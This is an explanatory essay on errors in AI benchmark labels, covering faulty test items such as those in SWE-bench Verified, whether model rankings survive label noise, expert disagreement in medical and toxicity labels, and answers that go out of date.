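Checking every item by hand is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for suspicious patterns in the scores. If a model's total score is a fair summary of its ability, the chance that model $i$ gets question $j$ right should follow

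$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-z_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It follows that models with higher totals should do better on every single question. A question that weak models pass and strong models fail is suspect, and the method sends it to an expert.

Truong and colleagues tested a method for flagging flawed benchmark questions. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions it flagged. The flaws included poor grading as well as wrong answers. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), the scorer rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the recorded answer was "$5". The method was also tested on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. It beat simpler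 statistics, but none of its three signals caught every bad question. GSM8K now has a cleaned version called GSM8K-Platinum.

A model's disagreement with a label is a good warning sign, but checking for disagreement misses errors that the model shares. If most strong models have learned the same wrong answer, they "pass" the question, and the question looks excellent. An audit based on Model B's predictions would never flag the four wrong labels that Model B reproduces.

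### SWE-bench Verified

In coding benchmarks, the label is usually a set of tests that a program must pass, and these tests can be wrong too. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified were wrong even though people had already filtered its 500 issues. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

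OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems. According to the newsletter Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected programs that worked. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, since OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 were faulty, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

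OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning the problems and their solutions were in models' training data. The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original programmer's version, a model that writes a different working program fails, while a model that has memorized the original passes. Model B got its four extra points through this kind of memorization.

SWE-bench Pro has since also become a standard test. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track it instead of the older benchmark. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has now investigated SWE-bench Pro in a similar way.

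### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks benchmarks have mostly not misled their fields despite error rates like these, because their main purpose is to rank models correctly. A field makes progress if it keeps the better of two methods each time, even if it doesn't know how accurate either one is.

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

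$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\%$$

A model that scores 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones. Because the slope is above 1, a lead on the old test became a slightly larger lead on the new one. For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The rankings changed little. The model ranked first on the original ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model ranked fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so chance could explain the change in order.

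The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test images, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely fitted their models to the old ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder. They restored the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

This is strong evidence that rankings carry over to new images, but weaker evidence that they survive wrong labels. Recht and colleagues deliberately copied the original labelling procedure, so they may have reproduced its systematic errors too. A model whose rank depended on those errors could therefore have kept it.

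In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed the labelling as well. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, like ImageNet, but shares none of its classes. A program picked web pictures whose captions resembled the definition of the class, and no person checked the labels, so they are far noisier than ImageNet's. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known image-recognition designs from scratch on the new data, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to recent networks. They fixed the limits on tuning in advance so that they could not nudge the results towards the ImageNet ranking.

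The nine designs had accuracies between 57% and 85% on ImageNet and between about 40% and 60% on the other dataset, but they ranked in the same order on both. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly proportional on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that clean labels may not be necessary for measuring progress.

The nine designs are milestones, some years apart. With gaps this large, their ranking is easier to preserve than a ranking of this month's leading models. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that designs with similar accuracy can have overlapping error bars. They also limit their claim to benchmarks as a tool for advancing research, which excludes scores used to measure what a model can do.

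### One label for each of many items

If only the ranking matters, cleaning the labels may waste money. Benchmark makers commonly pay several people to label each item, then record the majority answer. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) ask whether the money would be better spent on more items with one label each.

Suppose there is money for 1,500 labels on a yes/no task, and each label has an 80% chance of being correct. One option is 1,500 items with one label each. The other is 500 items with three labels each, where the majority is correct with probability

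$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$$

Voting cuts the error rate $e$ from 20% to 10.4%, which raises the factor $1-2e$ from 0.60 to 0.79 and makes the expected gap between two models 1.32 times as large. Tripling the number of items instead makes the average gap about 1.73 times as precise, since precision grows with the square root of the sample size. If two models have true accuracies of 85% and 80% and unrelated errors, the better one scores higher about 98% of the time with single labels and about 95% of the time with majority votes.

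Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is better than collecting any larger odd number of votes per item. They also computed exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings at smaller budgets, and single labels were best in all of them.

The theorem covers yes/no tasks and assumes that further unlabelled items cost almost nothing, which is plausible for photographs but not for rare diseases. It also defines the correct answer as whatever the majority of all possible labellers would say, so a mistake that most of them make counts as correct. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find out whether the instructions are clear and whether the labellers are biased.

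### Where the defence fails

The theorem further requires that the labels do not favour the worse model. Let $P_b$ be the share of items that only the better model gets right and $q_b$ the accuracy of the labels on those items. Let $P_w$ and $q_w$ be the same for items that only the worse model gets right. The better model's expected lead is

$$(2q_b-1)P_b-(2q_w-1)P_w$$

If Models A and B miss the same three correctly labelled items, they differ on four of the 100 items. A is right and the label is wrong on all four, so $P_b=0.04$, $q_b=0$ and $P_w=0$. A's lead is therefore −0.04, meaning it trails B by four points. Collecting more items in the same way would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

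It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty ImageNet labels, the ranking of 34 models hardly changed. But on the mislabelled images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes.

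Their method probably exaggerates the effect, because it flagged these images using predictions from ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18. A corrected label entered this subset only if the workers preferred ResNet-50's prediction to the recorded label. This favors that family of networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

More recently, Zhai and colleagues scored the same models on the original and corrected text questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

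| Model | Original | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 |

The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged, which supports Hardt. If the errors had been random, correcting them should have widened the gaps between models, but Gemini's lead over every other model shrank. On the revised items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The original errors therefore seem to have favoured some models over others, though not by enough to change the overall order. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the team also rewrote some questions and consulted models' answers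 during the revision. The team works at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but the corrections did not improve Qwen's position.

Wrong labels most easily change rankings when models score near the maximum, because a few bad items can outweigh the real differences between models. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on GSM8K after reviewers removed the faulty questions.

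*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares ImageNet models using new labels, which allow several correct answers per image. For the weaker half of the models, scores on the old labels predicted scores on the new ones well. The relationship was weaker among the stronger models, so a higher score on the old labels was weaker evidence of a better model. Several of these stronger models agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did.

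Stable rankings don't validate claims about absolute performance. Correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 8 to 12 points without changing the models' order. This makes no difference to someone choosing between Gemini and Grok, but it matters a great deal to someone reporting how close AI is to expert knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark partly as a way to help judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in OpenAI's safety framework. If faulty tests reject working programs, every model may look safely below that threshold, and the ranking won't reveal the problem.

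### Repairing a benchmark in use

*Every Benchmark is Broken*, by Gabor, argues that benchmark makers should publish small numbered corrections, as software developers do. To see how well AI could find the faults, Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well the tests covered each task in Terminal-Bench 2. This is a benchmark of command-line work whose tasks had received an average of three hours of human review each. Claude gave low marks for test coverage to 15 tasks. Gabor agreed with ten of these ratings, rejected two, and could not judge three. In one of the ten, the reference solution broke the task's instructions.

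A benchmark maintainer objected in the comments that constant corrections make results hard to compare over time, because rerunning old models takes a lot of work and companies withdraw many of them. Version numbers only partly solve this, because a withdrawn model can't be scored on the new version unless someone kept its answers. Keeping every model's full output would let researchers rescore it when a label changes, but not when the question changes too.

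To rank two models, a reviewer only needs to check the items on which their answers differ, because a label affects both scores equally when the answers are the same. For Models A and B, that could be as few as four items out of 100. Estimating absolute accuracy requires sampling from all the items, including those where every model agrees with the label.

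## Labels on which qualified people disagree

Qualified people can disagree about whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous or whether a joke is offensive, however carefully they judge. A benchmark that records only the majority's answer hides this disagreement.

Suppose a large pool of experts labels 100 yes/no items. They are unanimous on 60 items and split six to four on the other 40. A perfect system, meaning one that gives the majority answer every time, scores 100% against the majority labels. If we instead compare each of its answers with that of a randomly chosen expert, it matches on all 60 unanimous items but, on average, on only 60% of the split ones:

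$$\frac{60+40\times0.6}{100}=84\%$$

No system that gives one answer per item can do better, because the majority answer matches the most experts on every item. Two randomly chosen experts agree less often, about 81% of the time, since they agree on a split item with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. So a system that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may only have learned to give the majority answer, and isn't necessarily a better judge than they are.

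Majority voting discards the size of the majority, so an item with a six-to-four vote counts as much as a unanimous one. It also discards who dissented, which matters if the same people are outvoted every time. Some items have no majority, as in *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, where six specialists sorted skin specimens into two diagnoses, one of them a cancer. The researchers excluded cases with a three-three split when calculating the accuracy for each diagnosis, although these are presumably the cases on which a pathologist would most want help.

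### Carelessness, missing information and differences of judgement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. A tired labeller clicks the wrong button or misreads the instructions, and would answer differently if asked again. Clearer instructions, more labellers and a chance to discuss the item reduce this kind of disagreement. Mistakes unrelated to the systems' answers act like any other random label noise.

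Disagreement is harder to fix when it comes from missing information. A dermatologist who has only a few photographs can't feel the mole, ask how fast it has grown or order a biopsy. Careful dermatologists will then spread their guesses over several conditions, and hiring more of them would not help. A laboratory result might settle the diagnosis. Without one, the item is only partly solvable, and the benchmark should require probabilities as answers.

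People with all the relevant information can also differ in judgement or values. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou et al., 2021) cites interviews in which YouTube celebrities, journalists, politicians and activists had very different ideas of what counts as harassment, and a study in which giving labellers a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, and their own experience of harassment affected their judgements. More careful labelling would not remove this disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose judgement the benchmark should represent.

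The recorded labels usually don't show why labellers disagreed. A small experiment can help, in which benchmark makers ask some labellers the same question twice, give others more information, and check whether the remaining disagreement is related to the labellers' backgrounds. The results can still mislead, because a doctor who was taught the wrong rule will make the same mistake each time.

### Agreement statistics

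The simplest measure of disagreement is the percentage of items on which two labellers agree. When the class of interest is rare, this percentage can be high even if labellers often disagree about that class. Gordon and colleagues mention a collection of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of labellers called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the labellers were unanimous about only 1.3%, so at least one labeller dissented on roughly three-quarters of the tweets that a majority considered hateful.

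Cohen's kappa, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists among the standard measures, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller answered at random but used each label at their usual rate. Suppose two labellers each call 5% of tweets hateful and agree on 92% of all tweets. Chance alone would produce agreement of $0.05^2+0.95^2=0.905$, so kappa is only about 0.16. If each had called half the tweets hateful, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

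The low kappa seems fair here, although statisticians have described low kappa with high agreement as a paradox. These two labellers agree mainly about tweets that nobody would have reported. Out of 1,000 tweets, they would both flag 10, and only one of them would flag another 80.

Kappa does not show why people disagree. It also requires each person to give a single answer, but doctors often list several possible diagnoses, as *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) points out. Because kappa is one number for the whole dataset, it doesn't show how a system performs on the contested items.

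Reporting scores separately by level of agreement does show this. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) compared an AI system with dermatologists on top-3 accuracy, which gives credit if the recorded diagnosis is among the first three answers. The results for one of the two datasets are below.

| Agreement in a panel of dermatologists | AI | Dermatologists |
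|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two of three agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| All three disagreed | 63.0% | 61.6% |

The AI system was clearly worse on the easy cases and about equal on the others. In the second dataset, the dermatologists did better at every difficulty level, but their lead shrank from 23 points on the easy cases to 11 on the hardest.

This narrowing would be expected if the labels were becoming less informative. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the ground truth is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. For example, if experts split evenly on a yes/no item, a specialist's answer and a coin flip each match half of them. An AI system could therefore appear to equal doctors because the test contains many cases on which nobody can score well.

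### Scoring against the distribution of answers

One alternative to the majority label is to keep every expert's answer and ask the system to predict the distribution. A common scoring rule is cross-entropy:

$$L=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of experts who chose answer $k$, $q_k$ is the system's probability for it, and a lower value is better. On a six-to-four item, a system that gives the two answers 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.67. One that gives the majority answer 99% has a loss of 1.85, although both would be right by majority vote.

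*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* treats pathologists' annotations as probabilities, both to train and to score its tumour-grading models, because the pathologists often disagreed about which grade a patch of tissue should get.

The accuracy of the label distribution depends on the sample of experts, and medical datasets often have three readers per case. If experts in general would split 60/40 on an item, three of them will still all agree 28% of the time ($0.6^3+0.4^3$), making a disputed item look clear.

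Gordon and colleagues would rather measure how many people agree with a system's decision than how well the system predicts disagreement. A website must either delete a comment or leave it up. A system could get the best possible cross-entropy by predicting perfectly that 40% of people will object to a decision, but those people would still object.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Some recorded answers are accidental errors, and comparing decisions with everyone's recorded answers would count those errors as opinions. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to estimate each person's *primary label*, the answer they would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

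They start with labellers who happened to see an item twice. If a person departs from their primary label with probability $f$, their two answers to a yes/no question differ with probability $r=2f(1-f)$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Few people label any given item twice, so the method pools items with similar levels of disagreement. In a large set of online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, people changed their answer 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of labellers had called toxic. This gives $f=0.176$.

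The next step removes the estimated slips. If a share $p$ of labellers gave an answer, the estimated share who really hold that view is

$$p^*=\frac{\max(p-f,\,0)}{1-2f}$$

For a comment with six votes for toxic and four against, the formula gives about 65% and 35%. (The paper's worked example gives 54% and 28%, which does not follow from its formula.) When the dissenters are so few that slips alone could explain them, the method treats the item as unanimous. It then draws at least ten new labels per item from the adjusted shares and scores the system against all of them with any ordinary measure. Applying the same $f$ to the 40 split items in the opening example would raise the ceiling from 84% to about 86%.

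For the Jigsaw comments, Gordon and colleagues trained a model with a popular design from a public competition and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against the adjusted labels. A hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority answer fell from 1.0 to 0.734. Its recall, the share of "toxic" judgements it reproduces, was 0.494, so even after the correction for slips, about half of all "toxic" judgements were about comments that the majority found acceptable.

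For other tasks, Gordon and colleagues report the oracle's accuracy.

| Task | Against all recorded answers | After removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of climate articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The paper describes the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of the other measures. The real model's recall on the Jigsaw comments, 0.499, was slightly higher than the oracle's, and a system that ranked comments by the share of people who found them toxic could achieve a higher AUC than the oracle.

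The correction is also quite rough. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 577 comments that at least one person had judged three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their real opinion. The correction brought the measured accuracy about 27% closer to the accuracy computed from those opinions, and the AUC about 36% closer, so most of the gap remained. When nobody has judged an item twice, the method estimates slips from patterns across labellers, similar to how a film service predicts ratings. On Jigsaw, that version gave the oracle an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734.

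More seriously, the method counts any stable answer as valid. Much of the 9% left over on CIFAR-10 probably comes from mistakes and blurry pictures, since people don't hold competing values about whether a small picture shows a cat or a dog.

### Uncertain diagnoses in dermatology

Stutz and colleagues studied an existing skin-disease dataset in which systems use three photographs to choose among 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had each given a ranked list of possible conditions for each case. Earlier studies gave a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third for each third and so on, then treated the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

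In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, but haemangioma tended to rank higher. If tied conditions each get the full points for their shared rank, haemangioma scores 3.5 points and melanoma 3.33. One classifier's top three conditions were haemangioma and two kinds of mole. Another's were haemangioma, melanoma and an ordinary mole. With haemangioma as the label, both classifiers get full credit, although the first omitted melanoma, which five of the six dermatologists had listed.

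Instead of fixing one answer, Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to draw many versions of the ground truth that fitted the dermatologists' lists. The draws vary more if one trusts the dermatologists less. A system's adjusted accuracy over $n$ cases is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(t_i\in C_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the system's list for case $i$ and $t_i$ is the top condition in a random draw. In the example, the classifier that omitted melanoma gets 0.70 under one statistical model and 0.52 under another, while its rival gets 1.00 and 0.99.

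They applied this to four classifiers. In at least a quarter of the cases, it was substantially uncertain which condition ranked first. The usual method typically overstated accuracy, and even at a fixed level of trust, accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. A draw that lowers one classifier's score may lower the others' too, so the gaps between scores are probably steadier than the scores themselves.

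The classifiers did much worse, and ranked differently against each other, when their top two or three conditions had to match the whole top two or three in the ground truth. Part of the drop comes from the stricter rule, which gives no credit to a system that gets two of three conditions right. But a patient may well be alarmed to see an unlikely cancer listed third.

Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the ground truth more certain, as expected with fewer classes. But many cases remained uncertain, so a claim such as "90% accuracy on high-risk cases" is hard to interpret because it is unclear which cases are high-risk.

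Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information and inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. This informal exercise suggests that better labellers would not have helped much. The statistical model can't confirm this because it uses only the dermatologists' answers, not the photographs. It also can't determine how much to trust those answers, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of trust levels.

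### Predicting how particular people would judge

When people differ in values, the overall split in their labels is not enough, because it depends on who happened to be labelling. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that majority voting overrides minority groups without anyone having decided that it should. Their system learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new item. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example one that is half women, and the system selects labellers who fit that description and predicts their verdict.

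Suppose 30% of users in general would call a comment toxic, but 80% of the group it mocks would. A jury of ten with one member from that group would produce 3.5 votes for toxic on average. With six members from the group, the average would rise to 6, only because the jury's composition changed.

Stanford HAI reports that content moderators who tried a system for choosing juries of labellers picked juries more diverse than the dataset's full pool of labellers, which changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. Those decisions therefore depended on the choice of judges, though the new ones are not necessarily more correct.

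Predicted votes are a poor substitute for real ones in a benchmark. A benchmark that used them would score one system against another system's predictions, which are likely to be least accurate for groups with few labellers in the data. Recruiting members of the relevant group to label the test items would be better.

### Agreement among expert graders

Many newer evaluations of language models ask for long pieces of work with no single correct answer, so experts have to grade the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, reports how often its graders agree. The graders compared a model's work with a human professional's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They worked in the occupation each task came from and weren't told which work was the model's. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. A comparison took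 over an hour on average.

In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A grader that always sided with the majority of experts might match a random expert more than 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, if every comparison were equally contested, 71% agreement would mean that about 82% of experts took the majority side each time, since $0.82^2+0.18^2\approx0.71$. A perfect grader would then match a random expert 82% of the time. If instead experts were unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 71%. The automated grader is therefore between 5 and 16 points below the best possible agreement. The paper still recommends human experts.

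Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 2025 models tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. This average could come from a model that clearly matches professionals on half the tasks and clearly fails on the rest, or from one whose work divides graders on nearly every task. The difference matters to an employer choosing which tasks to hand over. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

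### Keeping the disagreement or committing to an answer

*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement among labellers as one of the main causes of low-quality labels. It also names bias from labellers' personal and demographic backgrounds as a cause, whereas the jury method treats that bias as something to represent. The paper argues that a benchmark can't compare systems properly without reliable answers.

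Some evidence suggests that settling on one label when labellers disagree does little harm to rankings. *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, a study of answers to hospital patients' questions, found that the ranking of systems was stable under two ways of combining the labels and similar with fewer labels. However, the labellers were medical students, and the researchers expect that some disagreement would remain even if practising clinicians discussed the cases.

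A medical diagnosis usually has a correct answer. The patient in the dermatology example either had melanoma or did not, whatever the six dermatologists wrote. If a reliable biopsy result exists, the benchmark should use it as the label. It would be a mistake in this case to treat every doctor's stable opinion as a valid answer, as disagreement deconvolution does.

If a scan could show either a haemangioma or a cancer and there is no biopsy, labelling it haemangioma rewards a classifier for ignoring a plausible cancer. *Data annotation and its evaluation in artificial intelligence-based anatomy recognition* notes that some researchers have proposed discussion among experts as a high-quality standard. Discussion can correct slips, but it can't replace a missing test. It is better to record how expert opinion was divided and score the classifier's probabilities against that. *The problem with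 the 'truth'* recommends this for endometriosis, where scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict, so even the supposed gold standards leave doubt. However, the share of doctors who suspect a disease is not the probability that the patient has it, because they can all overlook the same sign and agree on the wrong diagnosis. Researchers should therefore check these shares against later outcomes where they can.

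No test can settle whether a joke is offensive in the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. If four in ten people find the joke offensive, they have not made an error, but the platform still has to decide whether to remove it. If it follows the majority label, the decision depends on who was hired to label. It is better to state a rule, such as removing a comment if at least 30% of the people it targets find it offensive. Each label then has a definite answer that a survey could check, and the benchmark score supports a narrower claim, about that group and threshold rather than offensiveness in general. If the platform's moderators decide instead, the label records an official decision, and those decisions may also be inconsistent.

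All of this requires individual labels, which benchmark makers don't always publish in usable form. SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs, merges the diagnoses of up to three dermatologists into one list without recording who gave which. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with one dermatologist at a time. The researchers first had to reconstruct the separate lists, a step that anonymous labeller numbers would have made unnecessary. Each dermatologist had entered diagnoses in descending order of confidence, so the researchers treated a rise in confidence as a likely sign of a new person.

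## Answers that change after the benchmark is built

A label that is correct when a benchmark is released can be wrong two years later because the world has changed, people have learned more about it, or an official body has redefined a term. Each of these causes needs a different correction.

SelfAware, a set of questions released in 2023 to test whether language models know the limits of their knowledge, gives China as the world's most populous country. Jiang, Chang and colleagues point out in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) that the answer is now India. The United Nations estimated that India overtook China in April 2023, so the label was out of date almost from the start. China is still the right answer for 2020, so adding that year to the question would keep the label correct.

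The accepted answer to a question can change because knowledge improves. In March 2025, astronomers announced 128 more moons of Saturn, which raised the known total from 146 to 274. The moons were already there, so a label of 146 was always too low, and 274 may be too low as well. If the benchmark is meant to test the actual number of moons rather than the number known at the time, its makers should correct the label and rescore every system, including those tested before the announcement.

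The definition of hypertension changed in 2017, when the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure threshold from 140/90 to 130/80. Using national survey data, Muntner and colleagues estimated in 2018 that this raised the share of American adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%. By this estimate, about one adult in seven newly met the definition without any physical change. The share for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%.

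Suppose a benchmark from 2016 records whether each person in a random sample of American adults has hypertension. A system that applies the 2017 definition perfectly would score about 86% against those labels. The labels and the system's answers are each correct under their own definition, so the benchmark's makers have to state which definition they use.

### How an outdated system can win

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answers have changed since its makers recorded them. A system that gives the current answer to every question scores 95%, while a system that gives the answers that were correct at the time of recording scores 100%. If the labels were updated, the two scores would be reversed.

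More generally, let $c$ be the share of items whose answers have changed. On those items, a system gives the new answer with frequency $u$ and the old answer with frequency $v$. Its score then exceeds its true accuracy by

$$c\,(v-u)$$

Random label errors only shrink the gap between two systems, whereas outdated labels favour the one with older knowledge. If 5% of the labels are outdated, and the outdated system matches all of them while the up-to-date system matches none, the up-to-date system must lead by more than $0.05/0.95$, or about 5.3 percentage points, on the unchanged items to rank higher.

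*ViAdminShift* (2026) comes close to this extreme case. It tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which changed the official names of many places. On 624 questions that gave no hint of the reform, a DeepSeek model gave the pre-reform answer 621 times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the current answer 37% of the time. Against pre-reform labels, DeepSeek would have scored over 99% and Sonnet at most 63%.

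### How many answers are outdated

Jiang and colleagues measured this for five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. An automated pipeline then searched the web for current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025, and the researchers counted how often those answers differed from the labels. The last column below is the product of the first two.

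| Benchmark | Time-sensitive items | Outdated among those | Outdated among all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, only 89.5% were accurate, so some labels would look outdated even if nothing had changed. If retrieval errors were spread evenly, the 24.2% for Natural Questions would be closer to 15%.

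The 63.8% figure for BoolQ also conflicts with others in the paper. GPT-4o-mini matched the retrieved answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, but it both matched that answer and contradicted the label on 17.1%. If both numbers come from the same run, the label and the retrieved answer agreed on at least 60.7% of the questions, so at most 39.3% of the labels can be outdated. Perhaps 63.8% is the share that was still current, in which case about 5% of all BoolQ items would be outdated, as in the example above.

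Jiang and colleagues also report how often the old labels penalised a model for an up-to-date answer. The rate was generally highest for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers suggest that old labels penalise newer models more. But the retrieval pipeline used these same two models. GPT-4o-mini extracted the answers, and Qwen2.5-14B checked whether the evidence was sufficient. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the retrieved answer for about 99% of the supposedly outdated items and only 17% of the rest. It's hard to see why a model would be right on nearly every question whose answer had changed but on so few of the others. The gap more likely arose partly because GPT-4o-mini was being compared with answers it had extracted itself.

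The study therefore supports a rough estimate of a few outdated answers per hundred. Whether these count as errors also depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. BoolQ pairs each question with a supporting passage, which is often outdated, and when Qwen2.5-7B saw these passages, its answers moved towards the old labels. That is correct behaviour if BoolQ is meant to test reading, but a failure if it is meant to test knowledge of the world.

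To keep labels current, a benchmark's makers need to know how often to check them. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate depends on circumstances. The name of a country's prime minister might need checking once a month in ordinary times and every day after an election.

### Forecasting benchmarks

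Forecasting benchmarks use questions whose answers do not exist yet, so the answers cannot have leaked into a model's training data. The makers name a source in advance and take the label from it once the outcome is known. ForecastBench (2025) issues a new set of questions every two weeks. Some come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates the rest from five data sources, such as the economic database FRED and the conflict database ACLED. The ranking is updated every night as outcomes come in.

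Once the outcome of a forecasting question is known, someone still has to read the source correctly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and other agents settle them in January 2026. Three agents using Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and one using Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert who settled 100 of the questions by hand found four errors. The agents had recorded the wrong outcome for two questions and had answered two others that they should have thrown out.

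Wrong outcomes do the most damage to confident forecasters. If a forecast misses the true outcome (0 or 1) by $d$, its squared error is $d^2$, and recording the opposite outcome changes this to $(1-d)^2$. When a share $e$ of outcomes is wrong, the expected loss rises by

$$e\,(1-2d)$$

If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the score of a forecaster who always misses by 0.05 worsens by 0.018, while the score of one who always misses by 0.2 worsens by 0.012. That 0.006 difference isn't negligible, though it is smaller than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) in the study, where lower scores are better.

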